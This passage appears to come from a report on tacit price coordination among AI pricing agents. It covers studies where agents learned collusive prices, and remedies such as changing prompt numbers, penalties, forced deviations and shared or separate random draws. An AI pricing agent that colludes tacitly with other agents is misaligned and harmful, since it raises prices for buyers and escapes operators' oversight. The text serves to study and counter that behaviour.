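Changing the numbers in an agent's prompt can weaken tacit coordination. When Tran and Yu added a low reference price to the prompts of 19 trained pricing agents, 12 adopted it in place of the price they had learned. All 19 ran on a very small model, so larger models may be less easily influenced. A penalty can also change learned behavior, but only if the agent detects its lower profit and adjusts.

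The experiments by Keppo, Garra, Bracale Syrnikov and their colleagues did not include a forced deviation, so they don't show whether a change broke a threat or replaced one habit with another. An operator should test this by forcing a deviation before choosing a remedy.

Some of these remedies also make useful cooperation harder. Different models are worse than copies of the same model at making matching choices when they need to, and a shared reading of accurate information improved prices in the experiments by Ross and colleagues. If the two buyers get a bulk discount only when they choose the same supplier, they would lose it three weeks out of four by each choosing at random.

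An operator can choose between shared and separate random draws for each task. Ezaki and colleagues give the example of software that traces a request through several services. Each service records only a sample of requests, and a common random number ensures that they all record the same ones. The two firms could give their buyers a shared draw when they want the bulk discount, and separate draws when one supplier cannot fill both orders.
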